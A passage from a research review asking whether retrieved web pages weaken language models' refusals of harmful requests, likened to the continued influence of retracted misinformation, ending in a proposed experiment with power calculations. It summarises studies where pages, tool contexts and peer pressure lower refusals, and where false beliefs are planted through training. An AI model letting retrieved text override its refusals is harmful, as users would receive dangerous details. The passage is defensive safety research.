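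The full conversation also included the model's own false answer, which a retrieved page would not contain. In a further test with 167 conversations, models repeated the false answer 70 times when the false claims were presented as fact, and 13 times when they were presented as unverified quotations. This fits the idea that labeling a claim helps, although presenting the claims as quotations also changed the rest of the conversation.

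Deleting the history does harm when some of it is right. Dutta and colleagues tried asking the question afresh whenever a model changed its answer. This eliminated the few false answers that had persisted, but it also reduced correct answers after a genuine correction from 163 out of 200 to none.

### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

In people, misinformation often outlasts its correction. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, report a similar imbalance in four open models. Each model answered a question, saw six invented answers attributed to "peers" and answered again. Models abandoned a correct answer 15.6 per cent of the time when the peers disagreed with one another, and 62.9 per cent of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. Six correct peers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from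 32.7 to 51.5 per cent.

Part of this imbalance comes from the design. In the comparison group, where the peers disagreed, three of the six gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the group was already pushing models towards the right answer. As Qu and colleagues acknowledge, the questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder.

The imbalance also depends on how one measures it. For Qwen2.5-7B, wrong peers raised harmful changes from 4.1 to 95.5 per cent, and correct peers raised helpful changes from 55.6 to 98.2 per cent. The first rise is more than twice as large, but each covers about 95 per cent of the distance to 100. For Mistral-7B, each rise covers about 20 per cent of that distance. Only Gemma and Llama were clearly easier to mislead than to correct on this measure. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models generally hold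 on to falsehoods, and it involved votes, not documents or retractions.

### Can a model recognise harm and still answer?

A model may answer a harmful request because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it represents the harm but refuses less readily. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in models with tools. They calculated the difference between a model's average internal states for harmful and harmless requests, and used it as a scale for how strongly the model represented a new request as harmful. The states came from the position just before the first word of the model's reply.

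A scale for harm derived from ordinary conversation also worked when the model could see tools. When a harmful and a harmless request were picked at random, the harmful one scored higher 76 to 91 per cent of the time across the eight models, compared with 81 to 95 per cent in conversation and 50 per cent by chance. The information about harm was therefore mostly still present with tools.

At similar harm readings, models refused more often in conversation than with tools. The gap was widest among the requests with the lowest readings, where refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. With tools, the models seem to have refused only when the reading was high.

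This resembles Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts mostly change how readily models refuse. If retrieved pages also raise the level of harm needed for a refusal, a warning could restore refusals by lowering that level, even if the model kept using the page. But the added text in this study was a list of tools, which can change how a model encodes the request that follows. A retrieved page usually comes after the request, so it can't change that encoding. The model also may not use a reading that researchers can extract from it, and even if the model does use it, the reading may not amount to a belief.

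Added text can also make a model more likely to refuse. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) studied eight models that refused more often after researchers added text to the end of a prompt. Between 41 and 92 per cent of the rise depended on a single direction in the internal states, while random directions had almost no effect. A similar mechanism may explain why harmful passages made one of Maskey and colleagues' models refuse harmless questions.

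No published study seems to have measured these internal signs of harm or refusal when a retrieved page is in the context, with or without a warning.

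## Does the comparison hold if a model has no beliefs or lasting memory?

Psychologists explain continued influence by what people believe, remember and trust. People disagree about whether language models believe anything, and a model keeps no memory of a page once the conversation is over. One might object that we therefore can't learn anything about models from research on people. The strength of this objection depends on what a belief is and whether continued influence requires one.

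### Belief as a disposition

On one common view, to believe something is to be disposed to act and speak as if it were true. A person who believes it is raining takes an umbrella, and says yes when asked if it is raining. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, point out that this view requires no particular structure inside the believer, and conclude that some AI agents built around a language model would count as having beliefs. The philosopher Schwitzgebel defends a version called superficialism, which also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his version, a system that only acts in the right ways would be a borderline case of belief.

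The best evidence for applying this view to models comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, bets and decisions, and tried to summarise them with one number between 0 and 1, the model's apparent degree of belief. In the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the outputs predicted the others well, putting pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less consistent.

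A model that answers consistently may still change its answer when challenged. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged 16 models on five well-established facts, such as that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used social pressure and general scepticism about knowledge, but offered no evidence against the facts. In some conversations, models gave up a fact or suspended judgement on it, although some newer models resisted for longer. Sokol and colleagues conclude that these facts were not core beliefs, which is compatible with the models having less stable beliefs.

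A behavioural definition can also make the question trivial. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in belief as any change in a model's stated views or choice of actions after it has read something. By that standard, a model that refuses less after reading a page has changed its beliefs whatever the cause, so saying that its beliefs changed doesn't explain why it refuses less.

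### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs. To find out which of two events a person thinks more likely, a researcher can offer a dollar if one of them happens and let the person choose which. A model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can read every number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false. They would call it belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions:

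- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it stays the same when someone rewords a sentence, and it marks a sentence and its denial in opposite ways.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for every subject, from geography to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

Their best argument is against the claim that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people track the truth about many things because it is useful. A model could likewise learn to represent what is true because this helps it predict text.

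Showing that a model actually does this is harder. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe, a small separate program trained to predict from a model's internal states whether a sentence is true. On plain statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", it was right more than 80 per cent of the time. When they added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to 40 to 60 per cent, about what guessing would give. The probe had apparently learned to detect something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has a state that meets all four conditions.

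### Changing what a model seems to believe

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, went further and tested the effect of changing a belief-like state. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for answers such as the name of a politician born in New York City, and collected the wrong ones. They kept only those that the model could recognise as wrong, judging by its replies to separate questions such as where the politician was born. They then put each answer back into the context as the start of the model's own reply and let it continue. The models took back between 1.5 and 26 per cent of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question.

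A possible explanation comes from a probe trained on unrelated questions, which was poor at predicting whether an answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would take it back. Yang and Jia call what the probe measures the model's momentary belief, and it often conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

To change this state, they subtracted the average internal state after wrong answers from the average after right ones to get a direction from "wrong" to "right". Pushing the state at the last token of an answer towards "wrong" made the models take back more than 70 per cent of their answers, while pushing it towards "right" made them take back almost none. On the questions with two requirements, like the one about the politician, Llama-3.1-8B stopped right after the name 74 per cent of the time without a push. When pushed towards "wrong", it almost never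 stopped there and often went on to state facts, such as a birthplace, that exposed the mistake.

The 70 per cent includes correct answers, so the push made models doubt their answers in general rather than helping them find the errors. By Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, the state does well on use but badly on accuracy, at least for these answers. One could call it a belief or just a readiness to check. The experiment resembles continued influence in that a model stands by a claim that contradicts its own knowledge. But in the human experiments the researcher supplies the retraction, whereas here nobody told the model that the claim was wrong, and it had to produce the retraction itself.

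### Playing a role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot has no beliefs of its own, because it only produces what a certain character would say next. Their best argument uses the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks some yes-or-no questions and gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it can't have had one in mind from the start.

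One reply is that nothing in the context determines what the object is. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the context did contain evidence, such as a patient's details, and the most capable models gave consistent outputs across 16 prompts. Shanahan and colleagues could answer that a well-played character is consistent too. They also concede that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden note, and many current models write out their reasoning before they reply.

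In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan argued that something counts as a belief about the world only if the system can revise it in the light of evidence from the world. A model that consults Wikipedia comes closer to this, but Shanahan credited the larger system, not the language model inside it. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explained that this was a point about when to use the word "belief", and that less caution is needed as systems gain abilities such as retrieving web pages. A model with a search tool is therefore a better candidate for having beliefs than the same model without one.

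On the role-play view, a model might also stop refusing without any change of belief. Shanahan and colleagues note that a conversation can extend or overwrite the character described in the opening prompt. A retrieved page, whether true or false, might change that character from a cautious assistant to a researcher who writes up sources. This is similar to the explanation that the model stops refusing because the task invites an answer.

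### Does continued influence require a false belief?

A retracted claim can continue to influence people who don't believe it. In the fire and minibus experiments, students still used the old information even when they remembered or said they believed the retraction.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a test of belief from Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if it consistently asserts it when asked about it directly. By that test, many readers of the fire story would not count as believing the paint and gas were there, although they used them to answer other questions.

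People show the continued influence effect when they keep using information after it has been retracted, and a model can do the same on any of these views of belief. A lack of beliefs is therefore no reason to expect models to differ from people in how they respond to, for example, a specific and a vague warning. Whether a model has beliefs matters more for the claim that both effects have the same cause, because the psychological explanations make assumptions about the reader.

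### Which explanations carry over?

If people keep relying on a false cause because the story would otherwise have a gap, they must have a mental picture of the event and prefer it to be complete. A model may well represent events in a similar way, but it can set aside an article on a poison and decline to explain how to make it without leaving any event unexplained. The closest equivalent is a gap in the task, since a model told to search and answer has nothing to deliver if it sets the page aside. An offer of safer help would fill that gap, but it isn't an alternative explanation of an event.

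The idea of a lost "false" tag assumes that people can remember a claim without its correction. A model can't forget a correction that is still in its context, though it may give the correction too little weight. It can also use a claim while the tag is plainly present. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with one, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. When they used a method that translates internal states into words, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up far more often with a false fact in the prompt than with an empty prompt.

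For that measurement, the model mostly processed answers written by another version of itself, although the result was similar when it only read the prompt. The facts also contradicted what the model had learned in training, whereas an accurate web page would contain nothing for the model to register as false.

To distrust a corrector, a reader must consider how honest or well informed the corrector is. Models do respond to information about where a text comes from. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European Union law and asked which version applied. The models chose the corrected version 53 per cent of the time. When each version carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

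This was an easy test because the label revealed the answer, and using a label is very different from suspecting someone's motives. Distrust also requires a factual claim to doubt. A warning that web pages may be unreliable contains such a claim, while an instruction to check an answer for safety does not. If the page is accurate, a model would have good reason to give the warning little weight.

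People may keep relying on retracted misinformation because they store the retraction without connecting it to the story. Of the explanations for continued influence, this one requires the fewest assumptions about a model, because it involves neither belief nor forgetting. The claim and its correction only have to stay separate until the reader combines them. Causal attention keeps them separate in a model whenever the correction comes second, because the model's representation of the claim can't draw on later text.

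### Where the situations differ

Even a model with beliefs and a memory would be in a different position from a reader of the fire story, because the page it retrieves is often true. An answer based on an accurate article about a poison is dangerous partly because it is correct, so making models better at spotting falsehoods would not restore refusals in such cases. A closer parallel is inadmissible evidence, which jurors are told to disregard even though it may be true.

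Refusing is also a decision about what to do. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, so a false belief is defective. A refusal can be right or wrong, but it can't be true or false. The equation that Smolin and Wilder use to connect beliefs with yes-or-no decisions helps to show why this matters:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

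Here z is the degree of belief, β is how strongly it affects the action, and α is how ready the model is to act whatever it believes. Smolin and Wilder did not study refusals, but z can stand for how strongly a model represents a request as harmful, and the action can be refusing. Suppose that α is 0, β is 1 and z is 0.90, so the model refuses with a probability of 0.90. Adding a web page to the context lowers that probability to 0.60. The page could have lowered z to 0.60, which would mean it changed something like a judgement. It could equally have lowered α to about −1.8 and left z at 0.90, which would mean the model represents the request as just as harmful but refuses less readily.

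The refusal rate is the same either way. Experiments on continued influence mostly test people's judgements about what happened, so they are a better guide to changes in z than in α. When Rodríguez and colleagues gave models tools, the results looked more like a fall in α.

Unlike a person, the model also still has the text in its context, so it doesn't have to remember it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs", states that explain behaviour as beliefs do, whether or not they are real beliefs. On this view, the context is the entity's memory, but unlike human memory it preserves the exact words.

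Some agents have a memory more like a person's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents in a simulated town that recorded their observations in a file. The software later fetched the entries that seemed important and relevant. In such a file, a claim and its retraction would be separate entries, and the software might fetch only the claim, leaving the agent without the "false" tag.

Finally, a retraction is testimony, which a reader can believe or doubt, but a system prompt usually gives instructions, which a model can only follow or fail to follow. Even a statement of fact in a prompt can work like an instruction. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to treat such statements as its own knowledge, and it still sometimes handled them as instructions. If a model uses a page that its operator has told it to disregard, it hasn't necessarily disbelieved the operator, and better evidence against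 the page might not help.

The human research isn't only about testimony, though, since judges give jurors orders and the specific warning in the minibus experiment included an instruction.

### Claims learned in training

A claim that a model learned in training is more like a human memory than a page in its context is, because the claim lasts from one conversation to the next and the model can't reread the text it came from.

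In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They either put the claim in a system prompt or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as true. Both methods led the model to use most of the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The researchers then told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. After this warning, the model often gave up a claim from the prompt, but it usually kept one it had been trained on unless that claim contradicted basic knowledge, as a false law of gravity does.

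This suggests that text in the context should be easier to correct than a memory. But Slocum and colleagues followed each challenge with questions about the claim itself rather than tasks like the oven code, and direct questions can miss continued influence. Feng and colleagues set maths problems that required further reasoning, and an instruction to correct the false information helped much less with those.

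A model may learn claims from retracted scientific papers without learning that the papers were retracted. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79 per cent of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Gracia, who co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools, relied on a single AI model for the classifications. The count of papers, however, comes from matching titles and years, with a measured error rate of about 3 per cent.

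Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models failed to identify the retraction for 82 to 88 per cent of them. When they did report one, any detailed reason they gave was usually wrong. They reported retractions for only about 0.1 per cent of non-retracted articles, so they had learned something about which articles were retracted. The failures look like a lost "retracted" tag, although a model may never have read the tag, or may have learned it without connecting it to the article. Some replies stated only that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, which suggests that the model relied on its context instead of what it had learned.

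People find it especially hard to give up a false belief about what caused an event. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found something comparable when they trained a model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on these posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183, so the models often repeated the claim about arson arrests without the number.

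This doesn't show that models keep a cause to avoid a gap in an explanation, because they may simply have learned the wording. In a further test, the models learned that claim from passages that mentioned arrests for arson, even when the passages gave the correct number, but never from passages that mentioned charges. The models were also never told that the posts were false, so the experiment shows that a claim persists but doesn't test whether it survives a retraction.

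Another of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments did include a correction. They trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then on the true ones. When asked directly, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96 per cent of comparisons. The researchers then ran a game in which a program had to pick the capital from eight cities, using only a model's true-or-false answers about groups of them. The program picked correctly in 10.8 per cent of games, compared with 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. With models that had received the same correction but no false training, it picked correctly in 88.4 per cent.

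The program chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, far fewer than guessing would produce, and the models answered "true" to about half of the questions, whatever the right answer was. Training on false statements and then true ones had damaged the models' ability to answer such questions, rather than making them favour the false capital. An experiment that counted only wrong decisions would have mistaken this damage for an extreme kind of continued influence. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the program still succeeded in 82.7 per cent of games after the correction.

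Removing a claim from a model's parameters is also difficult. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to make two small models forget claims from retracted papers. With one method, an OLMo model's rate of exact answers fell from 87.9 to 44.6 per cent on the questions used for the removal, but only from 84.6 to 78.5 per cent on other questions about the same claims. Another method lowered both rates sharply in a Llama model, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge also fell, from 64.8 to 51.1 per cent.

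These difficulties don't apply to a retrieved page itself, only to harmful details that the model already learned in training.

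## Which predictions from the human research have been tested on refusals, and how could the rest be?

Six findings about people suggest what should happen to a model's refusals when it reads a web page and a warning. Researchers have tested only two of these predictions on refusals or harmful answers. Both hold to some extent, but three other explanations for the drop in refusals predict the same results.

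- Task: being asked to search and answer makes the model treat the request as a writing job.
- Topic: a page on the subject brings out what the model learned in training.
- Conflicting instructions: an order to use the page outweighs an order to be careful.

| Prediction | In people | In models | Verdict for refusals | Other explanations that predict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some effect remains after a warning | Residual shares of 0.42 to 0.70 for single warnings and instructions | Share of about 0.54 in the search agents of Yu and colleagues | Supported | All three |
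| A specific warning beats a general one | Shares of 0.42 and 0.66 in the minibus story | Gupta and Tanwisuth: clearer prompts raised refusals, but without retrieval | Untested | Conflicting instructions |
| A reason or replacement helps | A new cause for the fire cut the share from 0.92 to 0.23; reasons helped only sometimes | Lai and Huang: naming the source to prefer restored correct answers about the news | Untested | Task and conflicting instructions, for a replacement |
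| Repetition strengthens the effect | False headlines seemed more accurate on a second reading, even with a warning label | Yu and colleagues: reading more pages lowered refusals only slightly | Untested | Topic |
| Delay weakens a correction | A meta-analysis found this, but Johnson and Seifert's fire experiment did not | Feng and colleagues: early corrections helped most in maths problems | Untested | None |
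| Material against a claim can still spread it | Possible, but rare | Nawal and colleagues: opposing pages clearly raised harmfulness in five of eight open models | Supported in some models | All three |

Nawal and colleagues provide further evidence that a general warning leaves much of the effect in place. All their conditions, including the one without a page, used a system prompt that told the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. The share of answers graded 3 or higher out of 5 for harmfulness still rose from 28.7 per cent without a page to 47.1 per cent with one. They didn't test the model without the prompt, so we can't calculate what share of the effect remains despite the warning.

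The human research only partly predicted the result for opposing pages, since it would have led us to expect such an effect only rarely. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) reports a related pattern in a simulation where models write articles that later become source material for other models. Errors that an article mentions without endorsing can stay in circulation.

The most useful untested prediction is that a warning works less well the longer it comes after the page. People may fail to connect a late correction with the story. In a model, however, a late warning can be the last text before the answer, so it should work at least as well as an early one if instructions simply compete. A researcher could put several thousand words of neutral text between the page and the warning, keeping the warning directly above the answer. If refusals fell as the gap grew, the result would match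 a prediction from the human research that the other three explanations do not make.

The effect of repetition also needs a new test, because the agents that read more pages read different ones. The test would show a model a page once or three times, with unrelated text added to the single-page version so that both are the same length.

### Giving a psychology experiment to a model

Testing the remaining predictions means adapting experiments designed for people. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) recommended such experiments for discovering patterns of behaviour that ordinary performance tests miss, but warned that applying the methods to models brings complications.

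Models' training data probably includes descriptions of the human experiments, which complicates testing the predictions on them. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, examined this problem with a famous study of conformity, in which several people working for the experimenter give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented this as a routine task, but did so in 83.3 per cent of trials when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models almost never followed the group with either prompt.

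The specific warning in the minibus experiment also described a psychological effect. A model given that warning might act out the effect, or act out overcoming it, because the text describes what participants do. A fair test would add a version of the warning that explains the mistake in everyday words.

Familiar materials can have a similar influence. In another of Bose's conditions, the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable. Llama 3.3 70B then conformed in 46.2 per cent of trials with the usual lines, but in only 3.8 per cent when invented strings of symbols replaced the lines. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models with people on new scenarios. However, *CogGym* (2026) reports that models could identify some of the studies behind its tests, and that this did not seem to affect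 how closely their answers matched people's.

Tests of refusals have a similar problem because HarmBench and XSTest are public, so developers may have trained models to refuse the requests in them. That training could raise the refusal rate without retrieval more than the rate with a retrieved page, which would exaggerate how much retrieval reduces refusals. New requests would avoid this.

Wording is another source of error. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that models' responses diverged from people's when small changes in wording greatly changed the meaning. This happened even with a model trained on data from psychology experiments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can be sensitive to a change as small as a comma. An experiment therefore needs several wordings of each kind of warning,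 or its result may apply to only one of them.

Ding found that a missing comma could reverse a result. After a sentence like the one about the hunted deer, people become more likely to give the next verb an object, but most of the Llama and Qwen models seemed to become less likely to. The models were copying the style of the sentence, including its missing comma, and up to 29 per cent of their continuations were misleading sentences of the same kind. When Ding excluded these, all 12 models showed the human pattern. The people in the original study completed their sentences aloud, so punctuation could not affect them in this way.

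Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against treating human ways of solving a problem as the standard without justification. If a warning works best below the page in models but before the story in people, the prediction about position from the human research would be wrong, but the model would not have failed the test.

### The missing experiment

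The experiment would combine three things:

- Retrieval: no page, a page on an unrelated subject, a page that opposes the requested behaviour, or a page that supports it.
- Warning: neutral text, a general instruction to check the answer for safety, a specific instruction to disregard any retrieved page, or that instruction with a reason.
- Position: in the system prompt, or after the request and any page.

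This gives 32 combinations (4 × 4 × 2). The neutral text should be as long as the warnings, because any addition to a system prompt might change how often a model refuses. In one of Bose's tests, gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between groups of people. It refused 23.8 per cent of the time with no personality description, but about 2 per cent of the time when a sentence described it as either agreeable or sceptical.

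The instruction should specify which text to disregard. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), an early study of maths problems, told models to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, which left them to work out what was irrelevant. Here the instruction would refer to any page a tool had returned. The reason given for it could, like the one from Dietvorst and Simonsohn's judge, explain what would happen if reading a page could change which requests a model refuses.

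The researchers should choose the pages and save copies, so that every model reads the same text. If the models could choose whether to search, the results would cover different requests for each model. When Nawal and colleagues made fetching optional, Qwen2.5-3B called the tool for 85.1 per cent of the harmful requests and OpenAI's o4-mini for 1.4 per cent.

Editing one page into an opposing and a supporting version with the same facts would isolate the effect of its stance. For the unrelated pages, researchers could use the strict definition from Kukreja and colleagues, who count text as irrelevant only if it shares no entity, relation or topic with the question.

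The request should not mention the page. Most earlier studies told the model to answer from the text, which would contradict an instruction to disregard it. Nawal and colleagues came close to the right test when they had six models fetch an encyclopedia article about bicycles and then gave them a plain harmful request. Average harmfulness was 1.74, compared with 2.66 when the models had fetched a relevant page and the request referred to it. They attribute the difference to the subject of the page, but the wording of the request also changed. Adding a condition in which the models fetch a relevant page and then receive a plain request would separate the two effects.

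Another control would make the search tool available but return no page. Without this control, any effect of the tool would look like an effect of the page. According to *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), it is unclear which parts of an agent's context make it comply with requests that the same model refuses in a chat.

Each explanation predicts a different set of results:

- If models discount a page as people discount a retracted claim, the specific instruction should restore refusals when there is a relevant page and change little when there is none.
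- If the task is responsible, a relevant page followed by a plain request should cause little loss in the first place.
- If the topic is responsible, the loss should remain and the instruction to disregard the page should do little, since the details come from training.
- If instructions conflict, the loss should mostly disappear once nothing tells the model to use the page.

All 32 combinations also need harmless requests on neighbouring subjects, with the same kinds of pages, to catch general caution.

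Scoring needs as much care as the prompts. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) detects refusals by keywords and cautions that a low refusal rate means fewer explicit refusals but doesn't imply a matching number of harmful answers. Keywords can also miss refusals. Bose's software at first recorded refusals as unreadable output because the model wrote curly apostrophes and the list of phrases had straight ones. It would be safer to have people check a sample from every condition and to record whether each refusal was for safety or for lack of information.

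### Deleting the page

A researcher can delete a web page from a model's context, but can't erase a news report from a person's memory. The model's behaviour after the deletion is a useful standard for judging warnings, because it shows what a perfect instruction to disregard the page would achieve. Ding concludes from experiments with sentences and simple facts that adding a correction is weaker than removing the corrected text, but nobody has made that comparison for refusals.

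In a transformer, the usual design of a language model, the software also has to recompute every stored state that came after the page, as *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) specifies. *Memory as a cache* (2026) proposes a different kind of memory, in which deleting a text leaves the memory exactly as it would be if the model had never read it.

In a small test of that memory, deleting the evidence for an answer cut accuracy on a copying task from about 0.60 to 0.36. Accuracy stayed above zero because the models could still use nearby text and what they had learned in training. Similarly, a model could still give harmful details from its training after the software had completely deleted a page.

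The model's own words are another route by which a deleted page can have an effect. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) therefore defines deletion so that it also covers every later message that had the deleted one in its context, every message that depended on those, and so on. The experiment could use this definition to compare three versions of a conversation in which the model reads a page and writes notes before the harmful request arrives:

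1. The page and the notes both stay.
2. The software deletes the page but keeps the notes.
3. The software deletes both and recomputes everything that follows.

If refusals recover only in the third version, the notes are responsible for the effect. If they don't recover even then, the cause must be the remaining text, such as the tool call or the instruction to research the subject. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, keeping or removing a model's reasoning from earlier turns while leaving its actions and their results in place.

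This part of the experiment would be pointless without the notes, because if the software deletes a page before the model has written anything and recomputes all later states, the context is the same as if the tool had returned no page.

Deleting retrieved pages has drawbacks that a warning does not. Yu and colleagues found that access to Wikipedia raised LLaMA's score on ordinary factual questions from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5, and deleting every page would lose that gain. Deleting only the dangerous pages requires a way to recognise them. A safety filter that Nawal and colleagues tested flagged 39.4 per cent of the pages that fully supplied what a harmful request asked for, and 18.8 per cent of opposing pages. When given the request as well, it flagged 86.1 per cent of the cases, but it flagged 97.1 per cent from the request alone. Including the page did not help the filter, so an operator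 could have blocked the request instead.

Information is even harder to remove from an agent's long-term memory. *MemCut* (2026) tested deleting 456 facts from such memories. After the message that disclosed a fact was deleted, the assistant answered fewer questions about it correctly, but the remaining entries still revealed 85 to 99 per cent of the facts. After a more thorough clean-up that searched for related entries, the memories still revealed 48 to 86 per cent.

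### Why the warning needs its own control

Removing the information a test is supposed to depend on can show that a convincing result is misleading. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, gives the example of a test in which a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it's too small", and the model has to work out what "it" refers to. By 2020 models were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Researchers then removed the first half of such sentences, which should have made the questions unanswerable, but models still did better than chance because they were using associations between words.

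For a warning about retrieved text, the equivalent is to remove the text. Suppose that a model has these refusal rates for harmful requests:

| | No page | Relevant page |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Warning | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A study that left out the warning without a page would know only three of the four rates. It would calculate:

residual share = (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.50

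The researchers would conclude that the warning removed half of the page's effect. With the fourth rate, they can compare the warned model with its own baseline:

residual share = (0.90 − 0.70) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 1.00

The page lowers refusals by 20 points with or without the warning, so the warning has not reduced the page's effect. It has raised the refusal rate by 10 points whether or not the page is present. An operator might still want those extra refusals, but they are not evidence that the model disregarded the page. If the fourth rate had been 0.80, the share would have stayed at 0.50 and the original conclusion would have been right.

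The result here also depends on the choice of scale. In log-odds, the same four rates give a page effect of 0.55 without the warning and 1.38 with it, so the page seems to do more harm when the warning is present. The researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

Harmless requests would provide a second check. If the warning also raised the refusal rate for these requests from 4 to 12 per cent, the likely explanation would be general caution. If the rate stayed at 4 per cent, the warning might have helped the model recognise harmful requests, still without making it disregard the page.

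### How many requests?

Most existing test sets are too small to detect modest differences between warnings. Suppose that one warning gives a refusal rate of 80 per cent and another gives 75 per cent. A common standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. These correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve. If each condition uses different requests, the number needed in each is:

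n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05²

n = 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

By the same formula, the 200 unsafe requests in XSTest are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Each of Bose's conditions had at most 160 scored trials, so a rate of 80 per cent would have a 95 per cent interval of about 6 points either way.

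Giving the same requests to the model in both conditions reduces the number needed, because some requests are easier to refuse than others. What matters then is how many requests change their outcome. Suppose that the model refuses 10 per cent of them only under the first warning and 5 per cent only under the second. The difference is still 5 points, but the calculation becomes:

n = 7.84 × (0.15 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 460

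Running each request several times helps less than it seems to, because answers to the same request tend to agree. If 300 requests are run four times each and answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.6, the 1,200 answers carry about as much information as 1,200 / (1 + 3 × 0.6), or 429, independent answers.

The control for the warning requires a larger experiment, because researchers must compare two differences, involving four refusal rates instead of two, to find out whether a warning reduces the page's effect. With all four rates near 80 per cent and different requests in each condition, detecting a 5-point change takes 7.84 × (4 × 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 2,000 requests per condition. If the page lowers the refusal rate by 20 points, a 5-point change corresponds to a change of 0.25 in the residual share, so an experiment of this size could not distinguish a share of 0.5 from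 one of 0.6.

Testing many warnings at once also raises the risk of a false positive. For five planned comparisons, a simple correction lowers the accepted risk for each from 5 to 1 per cent and raises the original figure from 1,090 to about 1,620. Specifying the comparisons in advance helps, as Ding did. Ding recorded predictions before collecting the data for each confirmatory experiment and reported the ones that failed.

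At 1,090 requests per condition, testing all 32 combinations would require about 35,000 answers from each model, and adding harmless requests could double that number. A smaller first study could use the four conditions in the invented example, with the instruction to disregard the page as the warning, plus the conversations with deleted pages and notes. It would show whether the page reduces refusals enough to make the other comparisons worth running.
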